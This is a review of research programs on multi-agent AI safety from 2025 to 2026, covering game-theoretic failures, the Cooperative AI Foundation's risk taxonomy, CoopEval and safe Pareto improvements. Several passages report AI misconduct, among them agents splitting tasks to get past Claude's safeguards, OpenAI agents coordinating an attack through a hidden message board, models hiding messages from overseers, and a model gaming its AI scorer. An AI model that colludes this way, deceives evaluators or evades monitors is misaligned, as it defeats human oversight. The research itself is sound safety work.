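# Research programs on multi-agent AI safety at labs and nonprofits, 2025–2026

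## What multi-agent safety is and who took it up

Multi-agent safety is the study and prevention of harms that arise when AI agents interact. An agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions over many steps, usually a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots) with tools such as email, a web browser or a payment account. An agent's principal is the person or organization it acts for. Most safety research has studied one AI system at a time, asking whether it does what its principal wants and whether it could do something dangerous. Researchers in multi-agent safety study what can still go wrong when several systems interact, even if each has passed such tests.

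A multi-principal system is a set of interacting agents that act for different people or organizations, called principals. For example, a retailer's purchasing agent might negotiate with a manufacturer's sales agent over an order of packaging, with each agent acting for one principal. A company that sets ten agents to work on its own software also runs a multi-agent system, but one with a single principal. That is still the usual arrangement in 2026, according to *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, a call for research proposals that the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity, issued jointly with Google DeepMind and other funders. Procurement is one area where this is changing. Walmart has deployed negotiating agents for small contracts across thousands of suppliers, according to *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026).

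Liang and Xu had nine language models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba conduct 9,840 negotiations. In each, a buyer who knew the likely demand for a product bargained over quantity and payment with a seller who did not. The agents reached agreement 98.9% of the time and, before any penalty for delay, secured 95.4% of the largest joint gain available. But they took 2.98 rounds on average, where ideally rational bargainers would have needed 1.25, and when each round carried a penalty, they lost 21–34% of that gain to delay. Testing either model alone would not show this loss, because it comes from the exchange of offers.

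How the two sides split the gain also depended on the opposing model. When flagship models from different companies were paired, swapping which one was the seller changed the split by 7 to 18 percentage points. The patience that the prompts assigned to each side had an even larger effect. Liang and Xu deliberately left out the approval rules and human sign-off found in real procurement systems, so these figures should not be read as estimates of what real firms lose. They do show that a model's score in isolation is a poor guide to how well its principal will do.

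Some negotiation failures come from a single agent. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes a buyer's agent with a $500 budget that agreed to pay $900 for an iPhone, which a developer could catch by testing the agent against a scripted seller. It also reports that buyers with weaker agents paid around 2% more in retail negotiations than buyers whose agents matched the seller's. A test with a fixed script would not reveal that difference, and developers run few tests that would. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) complained in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that companies tested their systems in isolation. Eighteen months later, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson (2026) found only one multi-agent evaluation in developers' system cards (the safety documents they publish with a model), apart from some basic capability tests for Anthropic's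 Opus 5.

### Games, equilibria and commitments

Much of the field's vocabulary comes from game theory, which describes a situation by listing what each party can do and what each receives from every combination of choices. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) sorts these games by how far the parties' interests coincide. Under pure common interest, whatever helps one party helps them all, and a failure to act together is called miscoordination. Under pure conflict, as in chess, one side's gain is the other's loss. Mixed-motive games lie between these extremes. The retailer and the manufacturer are playing a mixed-motive game because both want a deal, but each wants the better price.

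The best-known mixed-motive game is the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each negotiating agent can either be candid about its limits or bluff. The payoffs below come from *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) and can be read as thousands of dollars lost relative to the best deal a side could hope for. Each cell lists the retailer's result first.

| | Manufacturer's agent is candid | Manufacturer's agent bluffs |
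|---|---|---|
| **Retailer's agent is candid** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| **Retailer's agent bluffs** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

The retailer's agent does better by bluffing whether the manufacturer's agent is candid (0 instead of −1) or bluffs (−2 instead of −3). The same is true for the manufacturer's agent, so both bluff and each side loses 2, although each would have lost only 1 if both had been candid. Mutual bluffing is an equilibrium, meaning that neither party can gain by changing its own choice alone. Moving to mutual candour would be a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off. In this literature, "conflict" means any outcome of a mixed-motive game from which a Pareto improvement was possible, so it includes lawsuits and exhausted fisheries as well as wars.

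Both agents in the table serve their principals faithfully, and the payoffs are the principals' own, so making either agent more loyal would change nothing. This is the simplest reason to think that alignment, the effort to make an AI system act as its principal intends, does not cover the whole problem. Current models also can't reliably avoid such outcomes by communicating. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma could communicate, but they all settled on the same strategy and defected (chose the selfish option) at the same time, which severely reduced their overall rewards.

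One way out is a credible commitment, a promise or threat that the other side has good reason to believe. If each agent could commit to being candid provided the other did too, each would get −1 by accepting and −2 by refusing, so both would accept. Clifton expects AI systems to change what parties can commit to, because they may be able to modify themselves and verify parts of one another's internal workings. The same ability can also make threats credible. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and one who conspicuously throws out the steering wheel forces the other to swerve. If both do it, they crash, and in Clifton's version each gets −10, compared with 0 if both had swerved. Agents that anticipate this have a reason to commit early, before they know what the other side has done.

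Collusion is a different kind of failure, in which agents cooperate against the interests of their principals or of other people. For example, the sales agents of two rival manufacturers might keep prices high at their customers' expense.

### From the agendas of 2020 to the first programs

Computer scientists had studied interacting software agents for decades, but machine learning's best-known successes came in chess, go and two-player poker, where players have no reason to cooperate. Using a rough keyword count, Dafoe and colleagues found that about 10–15% of machine-learning papers' citations to multi-agent research went to work on pure conflict, compared with 2% for economics papers. Three agendas from 2020 tried to redirect attention, for different reasons.

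Clifton's agenda appeared in January from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a nonprofit that works to prevent s-risks, or risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. He wanted to prevent catastrophic failures of cooperation between AI systems powerful enough to transform the economy, and he drew on research into why states go to war. In one of his examples, two countries dispute a territory worth *d* to each. The first would win a war with probability *p*, and each side would lose *c* by fighting, so war is worth *pd − c* to the first and *(1 − p)d − c* to the second. If both trust a simulator that gets *p* right, they can agree to give the territory to the winner of a simulated war. Each then expects the same share as from a real war, without losing *c*. Both sides must believe the simulator and abide by the result, which is difficult to ensure, so the agenda focuses on credibility and private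 information. The Center on Long-Term Risk says the agenda still influences its priorities.

Critch and Krueger approached the subject through the risk of human extinction in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (June 2020). They classified situations by how many human parties delegate to how many AI systems, and observed that most safety research assumed one of each. They doubted that this arrangement would last, because once somebody can delegate effectively to one powerful system, others will want a share in controlling it, and its makers or their rivals will want to replicate it. They left open whether people could manage the result without new technical tools. They cited the Montreal Protocol, which governments signed 14 years after scientists discovered the damage that CFCs do to the ozone layer, as a reason for hope. They also cited a warning example,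 the stock market "flash crash" of May 2010, which competing trading algorithms helped cause. They concluded that researchers should prepare before the need arose.

In December, Dafoe and colleagues published the most optimistic of the three agendas. Dafoe worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), then part of Oxford University, and his seven co-authors worked at DeepMind. They proposed a field called cooperative AI, which would build systems that can understand others, communicate, make commitments and support institutions. They described alignment as a "vertical" problem, between a principal and its agent, and cooperation as a "horizontal" one, between principals whose preferences all count. Researchers in the new field would take those preferences as given and look for joint gains.

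The Cooperative AI Foundation followed in 2021, with the mission of improving the "cooperative intelligence" of advanced AI. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* inspired its work, according to the Centre for the Governance of AI's page on the paper. Its trustees include Dafoe and Clifton. People in this small field commonly have roles in more than one program, so agreement between two programs is often weaker evidence than it looks.

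By late 2023 the foundation was giving more attention to risks. In a talk also titled *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond (2023), the foundation's research director, told other safety researchers that advanced multi-agent systems were coming soon, that they posed different kinds of risk from single systems, and that too few people were working on them. He conceded that few such systems existed yet. He announced a report on the risks, a new round of grants, postdoctoral fellowships, a negotiation contest for language models, and plans to propose multi-agent tests to the AI Safety Institute, which the British government was then setting up. The risk report came out in February 2025.

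### The programs of 2025 and 2026, and where they disagree

Other organizations published proposals at about the same time. GovAI's *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (January 2025) argues for shared systems outside the agents that would attribute actions to someone, shape interactions, and detect and remedy harm. Google DeepMind's *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) is about linked digital markets in which agents trade at speeds that often rule out human oversight in real time. *Distributional AGI Safety* (December 2025), by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, also from Google DeepMind, added the "patchwork AGI" hypothesis that general intelligence might appear first in a network of narrower agents. Anthropic's experiments followed in August 2026.

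University researchers had begun somewhat earlier. In 2023, Vincent Conitzer and Caspar Oesterheld of Carnegie Mellon published an agenda for cooperative AI, and Christian Schroeder de Witt of Oxford wrote about protecting networks of agents from attack. The dates in the table are publication dates, so the work will have started sooner.

| Organization | Type | Took up the subject | Main concern |
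|---|---|---|---|
| Center on Long-Term Risk | Research nonprofit | 2020 | Catastrophic conflict between powerful AIs |
| Google DeepMind | Company laboratory | 2020 (cooperation); 2025 (agent economies) | Agent economies outrunning human oversight |
| GovAI | Governance institute | 2020 (cooperation); 2025 (agent infrastructure) | Agents nobody can hold accountable |
| Cooperative AI Foundation | Grant-making charity | 2021 | Failures that arise from interaction |
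| Carnegie Mellon group | University | 2023 | Rational agents reaching bad outcomes |
| Oxford group | University | 2023 | Attacks spreading through agent networks |
| Anthropic | Company laboratory | 2026 | Harmless quirks compounding across agents |

These concerns are compatible, but they lead to different priorities, and the field has three recurring disputes. One is whether safety composes, meaning that a group of agents is safe whenever each member is. Anderson argues that it often does not, citing a hacking group that got past Claude's safeguards by splitting an espionage campaign into harmless-looking tasks for separate agents. Another of his cases gives some support to those who would fix the individual model first. During a test, OpenAI agents used a hidden message board to coordinate a real attack on the company Hugging Face, and Anderson thinks they were unlikely to have found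 the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat.

Researchers also disagree over whether agents that cooperate better are safer. Skill at cooperation would help the two firms in the prisoner's dilemma, but it would also help their sales agents fix prices. Dafoe and colleagues warned at the outset that cooperative abilities can be used to exclude and coerce others. The Cooperative AI Foundation therefore favours research that advances the beneficial skills faster than the dangerous ones. That policy works only if researchers can tell the two apart, which is doubtful for an ability like commitment.

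The remaining dispute is over who will supply the protections. The foundation and its partners expect market forces to solve some of the problems and leave others unsolved. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for both infrastructure and institutions for agents, and says the tools for detecting and remedying harmful behaviour are less mature. The negotiation experiments suggest where market forces may fall short. The weakest models in Liang and Xu's study accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations. Any firm has a reason to pay for a check that stops its own agent from accepting such contracts, but much less reason to pay for one that stops its agent from colluding on price, because its customers bear that cost.

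## The Cooperative AI Foundation's view that interaction creates its own class of risks

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a February 2025 report by Hammond and colleagues, is the Cooperative AI Foundation's fullest statement of its position. It classifies what can go wrong when AI agents interact. Its 44 authors include people from several of the field's other programs, among them Google DeepMind, the Center on Long-Term Risk and GovAI. According to a note at the front, authorship does not imply agreement with every claim.

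*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* excludes any risk that could arise in essentially the same way with a single AI system, and gives several reasons to think that many risks remain. Loyal agents can still end up in conflict, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Errors that are tolerable in one agent can compound when many agents pass work to one another. A group can also have abilities that none of its members has, and a developer who tests the members separately will miss them.

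Hammond and colleagues expect improved communication and reasoning to reduce miscoordination, but they warn that conflict and collusion may get worse as agents become more capable, because these problems arise from what each agent stands to gain. A negotiator conceals how much it would pay because concealment is profitable, and a more capable negotiator has the same incentive. Many proposals for keeping advanced AI safe rely on several models, for instance one that checks another's work, and these fail if the models collude. Even a developer who cares only about its own model therefore has some reason to study interaction.

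### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

The report sorts failures by whether people want the agents to cooperate and, if so, how far the agents' goals coincide. When wanted cooperation fails, the report calls the failure miscoordination if the agents' goals are identical and conflict if they are partly opposed. It calls unwanted cooperation collusion. It has no category for agents with completely opposed goals, because they have nothing to gain jointly by cooperating.

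Hammond and colleagues ran their own experiment on miscoordination with two copies of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model. They trained one copy on American driving rules, which require cars to pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and the other on Indian rules, which they described as requiring cars to pull left. The two copies blocked an ambulance in 31 of 40 simulated encounters, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. Because the researchers trained the copies on incompatible rules, the result shows only that two agents can each follow a sound rule and still fail together, not how often real vehicles would do so.

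The foundation's example of conflict is GovSim, a test in which Piatti and colleagues had groups of agents share a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Each agent gains by taking more, but the resource collapses if they all do. Even the most advanced of the 15 language models tested kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of runs.

The collusion case comes from German petrol stations, which began adopting pricing algorithms widely in 2017. Assad and colleagues found that adoption raised margins by 28% where two stations competed and by 9% across all markets with some competition. Hammond and colleagues read this as strong evidence that the algorithms had learned to collude, though the evidence is based on margins and the algorithms were much simpler than language models. Language models could also collude through hidden messages. In an experiment by Motwani and colleagues,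 GPT-4 got secret messages past an equally capable overseer in 26% of attempts and GPT-3.5 in 18%, while the much older GPT-2 could not do it.

### The seven risk factors

The report then lists seven "risk factors", or mechanisms that can produce these failures largely regardless of what the agents want.

**Information asymmetries** arise when one agent knows something relevant that another doesn't. A buyer can't take a seller's word that a used car is sound, so a sale that would suit both may fall through. Bargainers who are unsure of each other's limits face a similar problem, because a higher demand brings more if accepted but is more likely to be refused. Private information also gives agents a reason to deceive. Shearer and colleagues trained a simulated trading agent to maximize profit, and it learned to mislead other traders by manipulating a financial benchmark. Wang and Wellman found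 a more hopeful result when they studied "spoofing", a known method of market manipulation. Spoofers could adapt to evade improved detectors, but the adapted versions worked less well.

**Network effects** are changes in a whole system that come from how its members are connected. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 BuzzFeed news articles in different styles, such as for teenagers. After each rewrite, the model answered ten factual questions about the original article. Accuracy fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. Attacks can also spread through a network. Gu and colleagues simulated up to a million agents and showed that one doctored image could pass harmful instructions from agent to agent. Each tenfold increase in the number of agents added a roughly constant number of steps to the total needed to compromise them all. Many agents also run on the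 same few models, so they may fail in the same way at the same time.

Training favours some behaviours over others, as do customers' and developers' choices about which agents to keep. The report calls these forces **selection pressures**. Vallinder and Hughes tested three models of similar ability, Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini, by having populations of each play a repeated cooperation game in which later generations could inherit successful strategies. Claude populations cooperated about 80–90% of the time throughout. GPT-4 populations began at around 70% and declined, and Gemini populations were often below 60%.

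**Destabilising dynamics** occur when agents keep adjusting to one another. In 2011 two simple pricing bots on Amazon, each reacting to the other, ended up offering a biology textbook for $24 million. In the 2010 flash crash, the American stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Later research concluded that high-frequency trading algorithms did not cause the crash but contributed to it by exploiting temporary imbalances. In war games run by Rivera and colleagues, language models controlled eight nations, and all five models tested escalated, even from neutral starting positions. Theorists have shown that simple learning agents can behave chaotically, and more often as their number grows, but according to the report there were no known cases of such chaos in leading AI systems.

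**Commitment problems** can be risky to solve, because whatever makes a promise believable can also make a threat believable. Ransomware, for example, is more profitable if victims trust the attacker to restore their files. A commitment may also be believable only because nobody can stop it from being carried out. The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, or "Dead Hand", would have guaranteed a nuclear launch if the country's leaders were incapacitated, leaving little chance to correct a mistake. The report also cites an American missile defence system that shot down a British plane in 2003, killing both people aboard. The operators had a minute to override the system but trusted it to be right.

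*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* uses **emergent agency** to mean goals or abilities that belong to a group but to none of its members, as when a termite colony builds a mound that no single termite could. One scenario combines separate tools for planning research, predicting the properties of molecules and synthesizing chemicals into a system that designs dangerous compounds. The paper calls the topic speculative, and its authors knew of no case in which advanced AI agents had formed a collective agent.

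The last factor, **multi-agent security**, concerns attacks that use several agents or target the links between them. Jones and colleagues combined Claude 3 Opus, a capable model with strict safeguards, with Llama 2 70B, a weaker model whose safeguards had been bypassed. Alone, each model produced the requested vulnerable code at most 3% of the time. When they gave the difficult but harmless parts of the task to Claude and the harmful parts to Llama, the pair succeeded 43% of the time.

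Hammond and colleagues also tested whether a model would attack an AI overseer without being told to. They trained a small Llama 2 model on 120 invented documents that mentioned a trick for manipulating language models, then asked it to write film reviews that would score as highly as possible on a scale of 0 to 10. When told another model would score the reviews, it used the trick successfully in about 4% of cases and received a score of 1,000. It never tried this when told the scorer was human.

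### What the report recommends

The recommendations fall under evaluation, mitigation and collaboration. On evaluation, Hammond and colleagues want developers to test how well models cooperate, how easily other agents can exploit them, and whether groups of agents can manipulate people or get around safeguards. They also want researchers to check how well simulations match real deployments. For mitigation, they propose measures including secure protocols for interaction between agents and "peer incentivisation", in which agents learn to reward one another for cooperating. Peer incentivisation had worked only for simple learning agents in simple settings, and nobody had yet transferred it to language models. For collaboration, they recommend drawing on fields such as financial regulation, security and liability law.

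The main consequence for AI safety research is that tests for dangerous abilities should include other agents, and that researchers should find out which oversight schemes still work when agents collude. Governments have a role because competing developers may need to test their agents together but will worry about commercial secrets. The report suggests that AI safety institutes and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, could act as go-betweens. Liability is a harder problem because if neither the developer nor the user of an agent could reasonably have expected a harm, nobody may be liable, and responsibility is even harder to divide when several agents act together.

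Some of the proposed rules come from finance, such as automatic halts when a market moves too sharply. The report contradicts itself on another of these rules, which concerns the minimum price step. Its collusion section cites Cartea and colleagues as showing that a larger step can obstruct collusion, while its governance section cites the same work to support reducing the step.

The ethical implications mostly involve small harms that add up. Several systems may each be slightly unfair within accepted limits, but if they all disadvantage the same people, the combined harm may be serious. Privacy losses accumulate similarly, although researchers understand the mathematics of privacy loss much better. The foundation also worries that people with stronger agents will be able to out-negotiate or exploit people with weaker ones.

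### How well the taxonomy holds up

The table lists the report's 13 case studies as Hammond and colleagues classified them.

| Case study | Failure mode | Risk factors | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving rules | Miscoordination | Information, selection | New experiment, GPT-3.5 |
| Military escalation | Conflict | Destabilising dynamics | Five language models |
| Shared resources | Conflict | Selection, commitment | 15 language models |
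| German petrol prices | Collusion | Selection, emergent agency | Historical |
| Hidden messages | Collusion | Security | GPT-4, Mixtral and older models |
| Market manipulation | Conflict | Information | Simulated trading agents |
| News rewriting | None | Information, networks | New experiment, GPT-3.5 |
| Infectious attacks | None | Networks, security | Simulated networks of language models |
| Inherited strategies | Conflict | Selection, commitment | Claude, GPT-4, Gemini |
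| 2010 flash crash | None | Networks, destabilising dynamics | Historical |
| Automated deterrence | Conflict | Commitment | Historical |
| Combining safe models | None | Emergent agency, security | Claude 3 Opus, Llama 2 |
| Attacks on an overseer | None | Security | New experiment, Llama 2 |

The categories overlap. Eight of the 13 cases illustrate two risk factors, and five illustrate no failure mode. The report describes the factors as neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive, and says that some risks come from agents' incompetence or vulnerability more than from their goals. The taxonomy is therefore useful as a checklist, but an investigator could not use it to assign an accident to a single cause. The "collusion" label also depends on who is judging, since sellers may welcome price fixing by their agents.

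Emergent agency is the least settled category. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* states that it is the only risk factor without a case study, but the report's own table lists two cases under it. One is the combination of Claude and Llama, which the text seems to treat as a mere accumulation of abilities, and so not as emergence. Some cases also fit poorly with the rule that excludes single-system risks. GPT-3.5 did all the rewriting in the news experiment, and one model revising its own text eight times would presumably lose facts too.

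The report does not rank its risks by likelihood or severity. Its examples range from an AI assistant that books a table at every restaurant in town to the automation of nuclear retaliation. Hammond and colleagues leave likelihood and severity to future evaluations, which is reasonable given how few multi-agent systems existed in early 2025. But a funder or regulator who accepts the whole taxonomy still needs another way to decide what to work on first.

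Much of the evidence is now old. Nine of the ten experimental cases used language models from 2024 or earlier, several generations behind those available in late 2026, and none of the three historical cases involved language models. Newer models might handle the ambulance case better, but this doesn't mean that the risks were overstated. The experiment on hidden messages suggests that more capable models are better at concealment. Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* (September 2026) also cites findings by Li and Shirado that models built for stronger reasoning cooperate less in social dilemmas, where individual and collective interests diverge.

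Cecilia Tilli, the Cooperative AI Foundation's associate director for research and grants, made a more basic criticism in the foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* (November 2025). She argued that toy games with current models can't provide robust evidence of how advanced agents will behave. The games are too simple to generalize from, and in more complex ones it is hard to separate cooperativeness from general reasoning ability. Small changes in wording can alter what models do, and their training data probably includes the classic games. Models may also behave differently when they detect a test.

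Tilli's most worrying point is that current agents aren't very good at pursuing goals. An agent may cooperate in a test because it hasn't noticed that it could gain by defecting, and researchers could mistake this for safety. The objection applies directly to the report's results on shared resources and inherited strategies. It has less force against the security cases, where the experimenters showed that an attack worked, and hardly any against the petrol prices. Tilli thanked Hammond, among others, for comments, so this looks more like a program revising its methods than a dispute.

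### How the foundation's priorities moved

At the start of 2025, the foundation's high-priority grant areas included *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities*, under which it sought ways to measure what an AI system tends to do, as distinct from what it can do. Tilli's proposal developed that idea. Researchers would measure one property at a time across many different tasks, rather than watch agents play out a whole scenario, and would separately work out how that property affects the outcome when agents interact. The 27 suggested properties came out of a workshop at a foundation retreat and include spite, patience, keeping promises at a cost, skill at deception and willingness to punish rule-breakers. Tilli did not label them good or bad, because that depends on an agent's other properties and on where it is deployed.

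A difficulty with this approach is that some properties may not show up in an agent studied alone. Tilli's 2026 workshop paper, *Agent Properties for Multi-Agent Safety*, therefore includes "interactive" properties that appear only in relation to other agents. Tilli also acknowledged that the work might be sensitive to exactly how researchers define each property, and kept simulated games as a way to check predictions.

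By 2026 the Cooperative AI Foundation had extended its attention from individual agents to whole populations. In *The Science of Agent Networks*, it asks researchers to explain how individual agents' properties shape the system's behaviour, and to predict how that behaviour varies with the number of agents, their diversity and their connections. It also wants tests of whether groups of agents can resist shutdown or evade safeguards by splitting up tasks. Its other two priority areas are agent infrastructure and the oversight and control of multi-agent systems. Alongside its grants, the foundation published a memo on governing such systems, and its *Cooperative AI at the Athens Roundtable 2025* (2025) describes separate work on AI tools that help people cooperate.

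In its 2026 priorities, the foundation emphasizes collective agency, the topic for which the 2025 report had the least evidence. That is defensible if the aim is to fill gaps, but researchers still lack a practical way to recognize a collective agent. The foundation says on its page that several existing definitions either require an infeasible number of observations or are hard to apply to real systems. One of the definitions it cites is from a paper Hammond co-wrote.

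The foundation has also taken an interest in changing the rules under which agents meet. Tewolde, one of its PhD fellows, starts from the fact that whoever runs a platform usually can't control the goals of the agents that use it. With colleagues, he built a test called CoopEval to compare four mechanisms that might make cooperation worthwhile even for selfish agents:

- *Repetition* has the same agents meet again, so that each can respond to how the other behaved.
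- *Reputation* shows an agent's record to new partners.
- *Mediation* lets agents hand their decision to a third party, which can act according to who else has done so.
- *Contracting* lets agents agree on payments that depend on what each of them does.

In theory, the four mechanisms are equally good. Tewolde and colleagues proved that if every player strictly prefers some outcome to an equilibrium of the original game, each mechanism can support that outcome in a new equilibrium. The new equilibrium is "subgame perfect", meaning that no player would gain by changing its strategy at any point in the game.

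Language models used some of the four more successfully than others. Six models made more than 50,000 decisions across five games. The scores below are averages for the four main social dilemmas, where 0 is the result if everyone defects and 1 is the cooperative result.

| Mechanism | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.072 |
| Reputation, with partners' wider history | 0.227 |
| Reputation, with recent record only | 0.321 |
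| Repetition | 0.587 |
| Mediation | 0.695 |
| Contracting | 0.801 |

Giving agents more information about reputations made the results worse. Tewolde suggests that contracts work well because they state how the incentives have changed, whereas agents using reputations must interpret a long history before acting on it. He tested only one or two versions of each mechanism, so another reputation design might do much better.

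The researchers then let the more successful models become more common, as customers might by switching to agents that earn more. Without a mechanism, this selection eliminated GPT-4o, the only model that sometimes cooperated, and the average score fell to 0.021. With repetition, mediation or contracting, the average rose to at least 0.992. Selection in these games could therefore raise or lower scores depending on the rules, whereas the 2025 report had presented it mainly as a source of risk.

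CoopEval is still a set of stylized games, so most of Tilli's objections apply to it. Comparing mechanisms is somewhat more reliable than measuring a single cooperation rate, because the models and the underlying games stay the same. But in a related experiment, agents cooperated more when told that their partner was similar to them, and it made little difference whether the similarity score was meaningful or arbitrary. An adversary might be able to exploit that. Tewolde therefore proposes "mechanism cards", based on the documents developers publish about their models. Each card would record what a mechanism requires, how it performed and what safety failures testers observed.

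## The Center on Long-Term Risk's view that catastrophic conflict is the outcome to prevent

Tewolde built CoopEval to find rules under which agents cooperate. Researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk assume bargaining will sometimes fail under any rules, and work to limit the damage when it does.

The Center on Long-Term Risk exists to prevent s-risks. Mia Taylor's 2024 measurement agenda for the center gave its main concern as the deliberate creation of suffering during conflict between advanced AI agents. An agent that wants a concession has a reason to threaten whatever its opponent most wants to avoid, and if the opponent cares about suffering, the most effective threat may be to cause some. This suffering can occur even if neither side wants it, because one side may make a threat it can't take back and the other may refuse to give in.

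DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) defines "bargaining" as any attempt to resolve a dispute over resources, from algorithmic trading and lawsuits to diplomacy between national projects to build artificial general intelligence. AI systems that can make credible commitments could end up like two drivers in a game of Chicken who both refuse to swerve. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, which the center published in April 2026, DiGiovanni imagines two AIs that each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource before either can verify what the other has done. An AI could instead promise to drop its demand if the two clash, but an opponent who saw that promise could exploit it by demanding more, so each has some reason to make its demand irrevocable.

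Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, argue that even brilliant negotiators can end up with a result that both of them dislike, because a game may have several reasonable outcomes and the players have no way to know which one to expect. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2024), in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, add that an AI could become powerful without having needed to bargain well. These arguments show that catastrophic conflict is possible between capable agents, but give little indication of how likely it is. The center's case for prioritizing its prevention depends mostly on how bad such a conflict would be.

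### Replacing the fight and keeping the demands

The center's main proposal is the safe Pareto improvement (SPI), a change to how agents bargain that leaves every party at least as well off as before, whatever strategies they started with. Oesterheld proposed an early version in 2016 while working at the center, and he and Conitzer later formalized the idea and gave it its present name.

Macé and colleagues illustrate it with a game called Costly War. Two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, must divide a territory worth 100 units. If they fail to agree, they go to war, which costs each country 50 on average. The original game allows any split. To simplify the arithmetic, suppose each country must commit to demanding either 40 or 60 before it learns the other's choice, and they share any remainder equally. Suppose they can also agree in advance to leave the territory empty instead of going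 to war if their demands total more than 100. The table gives Aliceland's payoff first.

| Aliceland demands | Bobbesia demands | Payoffs without the agreement | Payoffs with the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 50, 50 | 50, 50 |
| 60 | 40 | 60, 40 | 60, 40 |
| 40 | 60 | 40, 60 | 40, 60 |
| 60 | 60 | −50, −50 | 0, 0 |

The only change is in the last row, where each country gains 50. The countries don't have to agree on what division would be fair, which may be what they are fighting about. The agreement also doesn't require either country to lower its demand, which would make it easier to exploit, or to raise it, which would make a clash more likely.

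The guarantee holds only if the demands stay the same. Suppose Aliceland thinks there is a 15% chance that Bobbesia will demand 60. Without the agreement, demanding 60 is worth 43.5 to Aliceland on average and demanding 40 is worth 48.5, so it demands 40. With the agreement, a clash does less damage and demanding 60 is worth 51, so it demands 60. If Bobbesia reasons the same way, both countries get 0 instead of the 50 each they would have had without the agreement. Economists know this problem from insurance, where people with cover take more risks.

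Another kind of SPI, the surrogate goal, deals directly with threats. An agent designs its successor to care about something new and harmless, such as the survival of a worthless object, slightly more than what the agent originally valued. Anyone who wants to extort the successor then does a little better by threatening the object. If the successor refuses and the threatener follows through, the object is destroyed and nobody suffers. For this to work, the successor must give in to threats against the object about as readily as it would have to the original threats. If it gave in less often, threateners would return to the original threats, and if it gave in more often, it would attract more threats.

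### What the mathematics proves

An agreement signed in advance leaves part of the problem unsolved, because each country must first want to sign. The center's theorists therefore studied when self-interested agents would each adopt an SPI without negotiating over it. They used a program game, in which each player submits a computer program that takes the other player's program as input and returns an action. One program for the prisoner's dilemma cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, both cooperate, and neither can gain by switching to a different program.

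Reading each other's code does not by itself prevent war. If Aliceland believes that Bobbesia's program will probably yield to any program that demands the whole territory, it makes sense for Aliceland to submit a program that demands it. If Bobbesia believes the same about Aliceland's program, both programs demand the whole territory and the countries fight. Each country has chosen the best program given its beliefs, which is called a subjective equilibrium, but those beliefs are wrong.

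DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, which they presented at the AAMAS conference in 2025, add "renegotiation" to such programs. A renegotiation program contains the program its owner would otherwise have used, called the default, and works in three steps:

1. It checks whether the other program also renegotiates. If not, it plays its default.
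2. If so, it works out what the two defaults would do against each other.
3. If both programs propose the same improvement on that result, each plays its part in the improvement. If their proposals differ, each sticks with its default.

A player can't expect to lose by adding these steps if it is certain that nobody will punish it for being willing to renegotiate. At worst, the proposals don't match and the result is what it would have been anyway. But requiring them to match brings back the original difficulty, because each player may propose the improvement that suits it best. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program specify a set of outcomes it would accept, which can depend on the other program. If the sets overlap, the players choose an outcome from the overlap for which no other outcome there is better for both.

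Their main theorem puts a floor under what each player receives. Call an outcome efficient if no alternative would help one player without hurting another, and let *E* be the set of efficient outcomes. Player *i*'s floor is the lowest payoff it receives in any of them:

*floor of i = min u_i(a), over all a in E*

In Costly War, every complete division of the territory is efficient. The worst one for Aliceland gives Bobbesia all 100 units, so Aliceland's floor is 0. Bobbesia's floor is also 0, whereas a war would give each side −50. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, any player whose program could leave someone below their floor loses nothing by switching to a version that also accepts certain outcomes at or above it. Once everyone has switched, nobody ends up worse off than if they had surrendered completely.

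The floor can't generally be higher, because a generous fallback rewards refusal. If Aliceland offered to settle any clash with a fair lottery for the whole territory, worth 50 to each side, Bobbesia would get 40 by accepting a demand for 60 and 50 by refusing it. Bobbesia would refuse, and Aliceland would regret the offer. A fallback worth 0 gives Bobbesia no reason to turn down a demand it would otherwise have accepted, but the territory may go to waste. The floor also protects a player only as well as surrendering would, which is fine in a dispute over land but not when the opponent would use a complete victory to do something terrible.

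The theorem needs several assumptions:

- The players know one another's payoffs, can read one another's code exactly and submit their programs simultaneously. Every program must finish running and return an action.
- Each player is certain that the others won't bargain harder because it is willing to renegotiate, or because it has added the outcomes that secure the floor.
- A player who expects to do equally well with two programs chooses the one that accepts more outcomes.
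- If both sets grow to include outcomes that everyone likes at least as much as the current result, the rule for choosing from the overlap must not leave anyone worse off.

Macé and colleagues mention a further condition, that agents either don't treat their own choice of program as evidence about what others will choose, or ignore such evidence. This condition may not hold for two copies of the same model.

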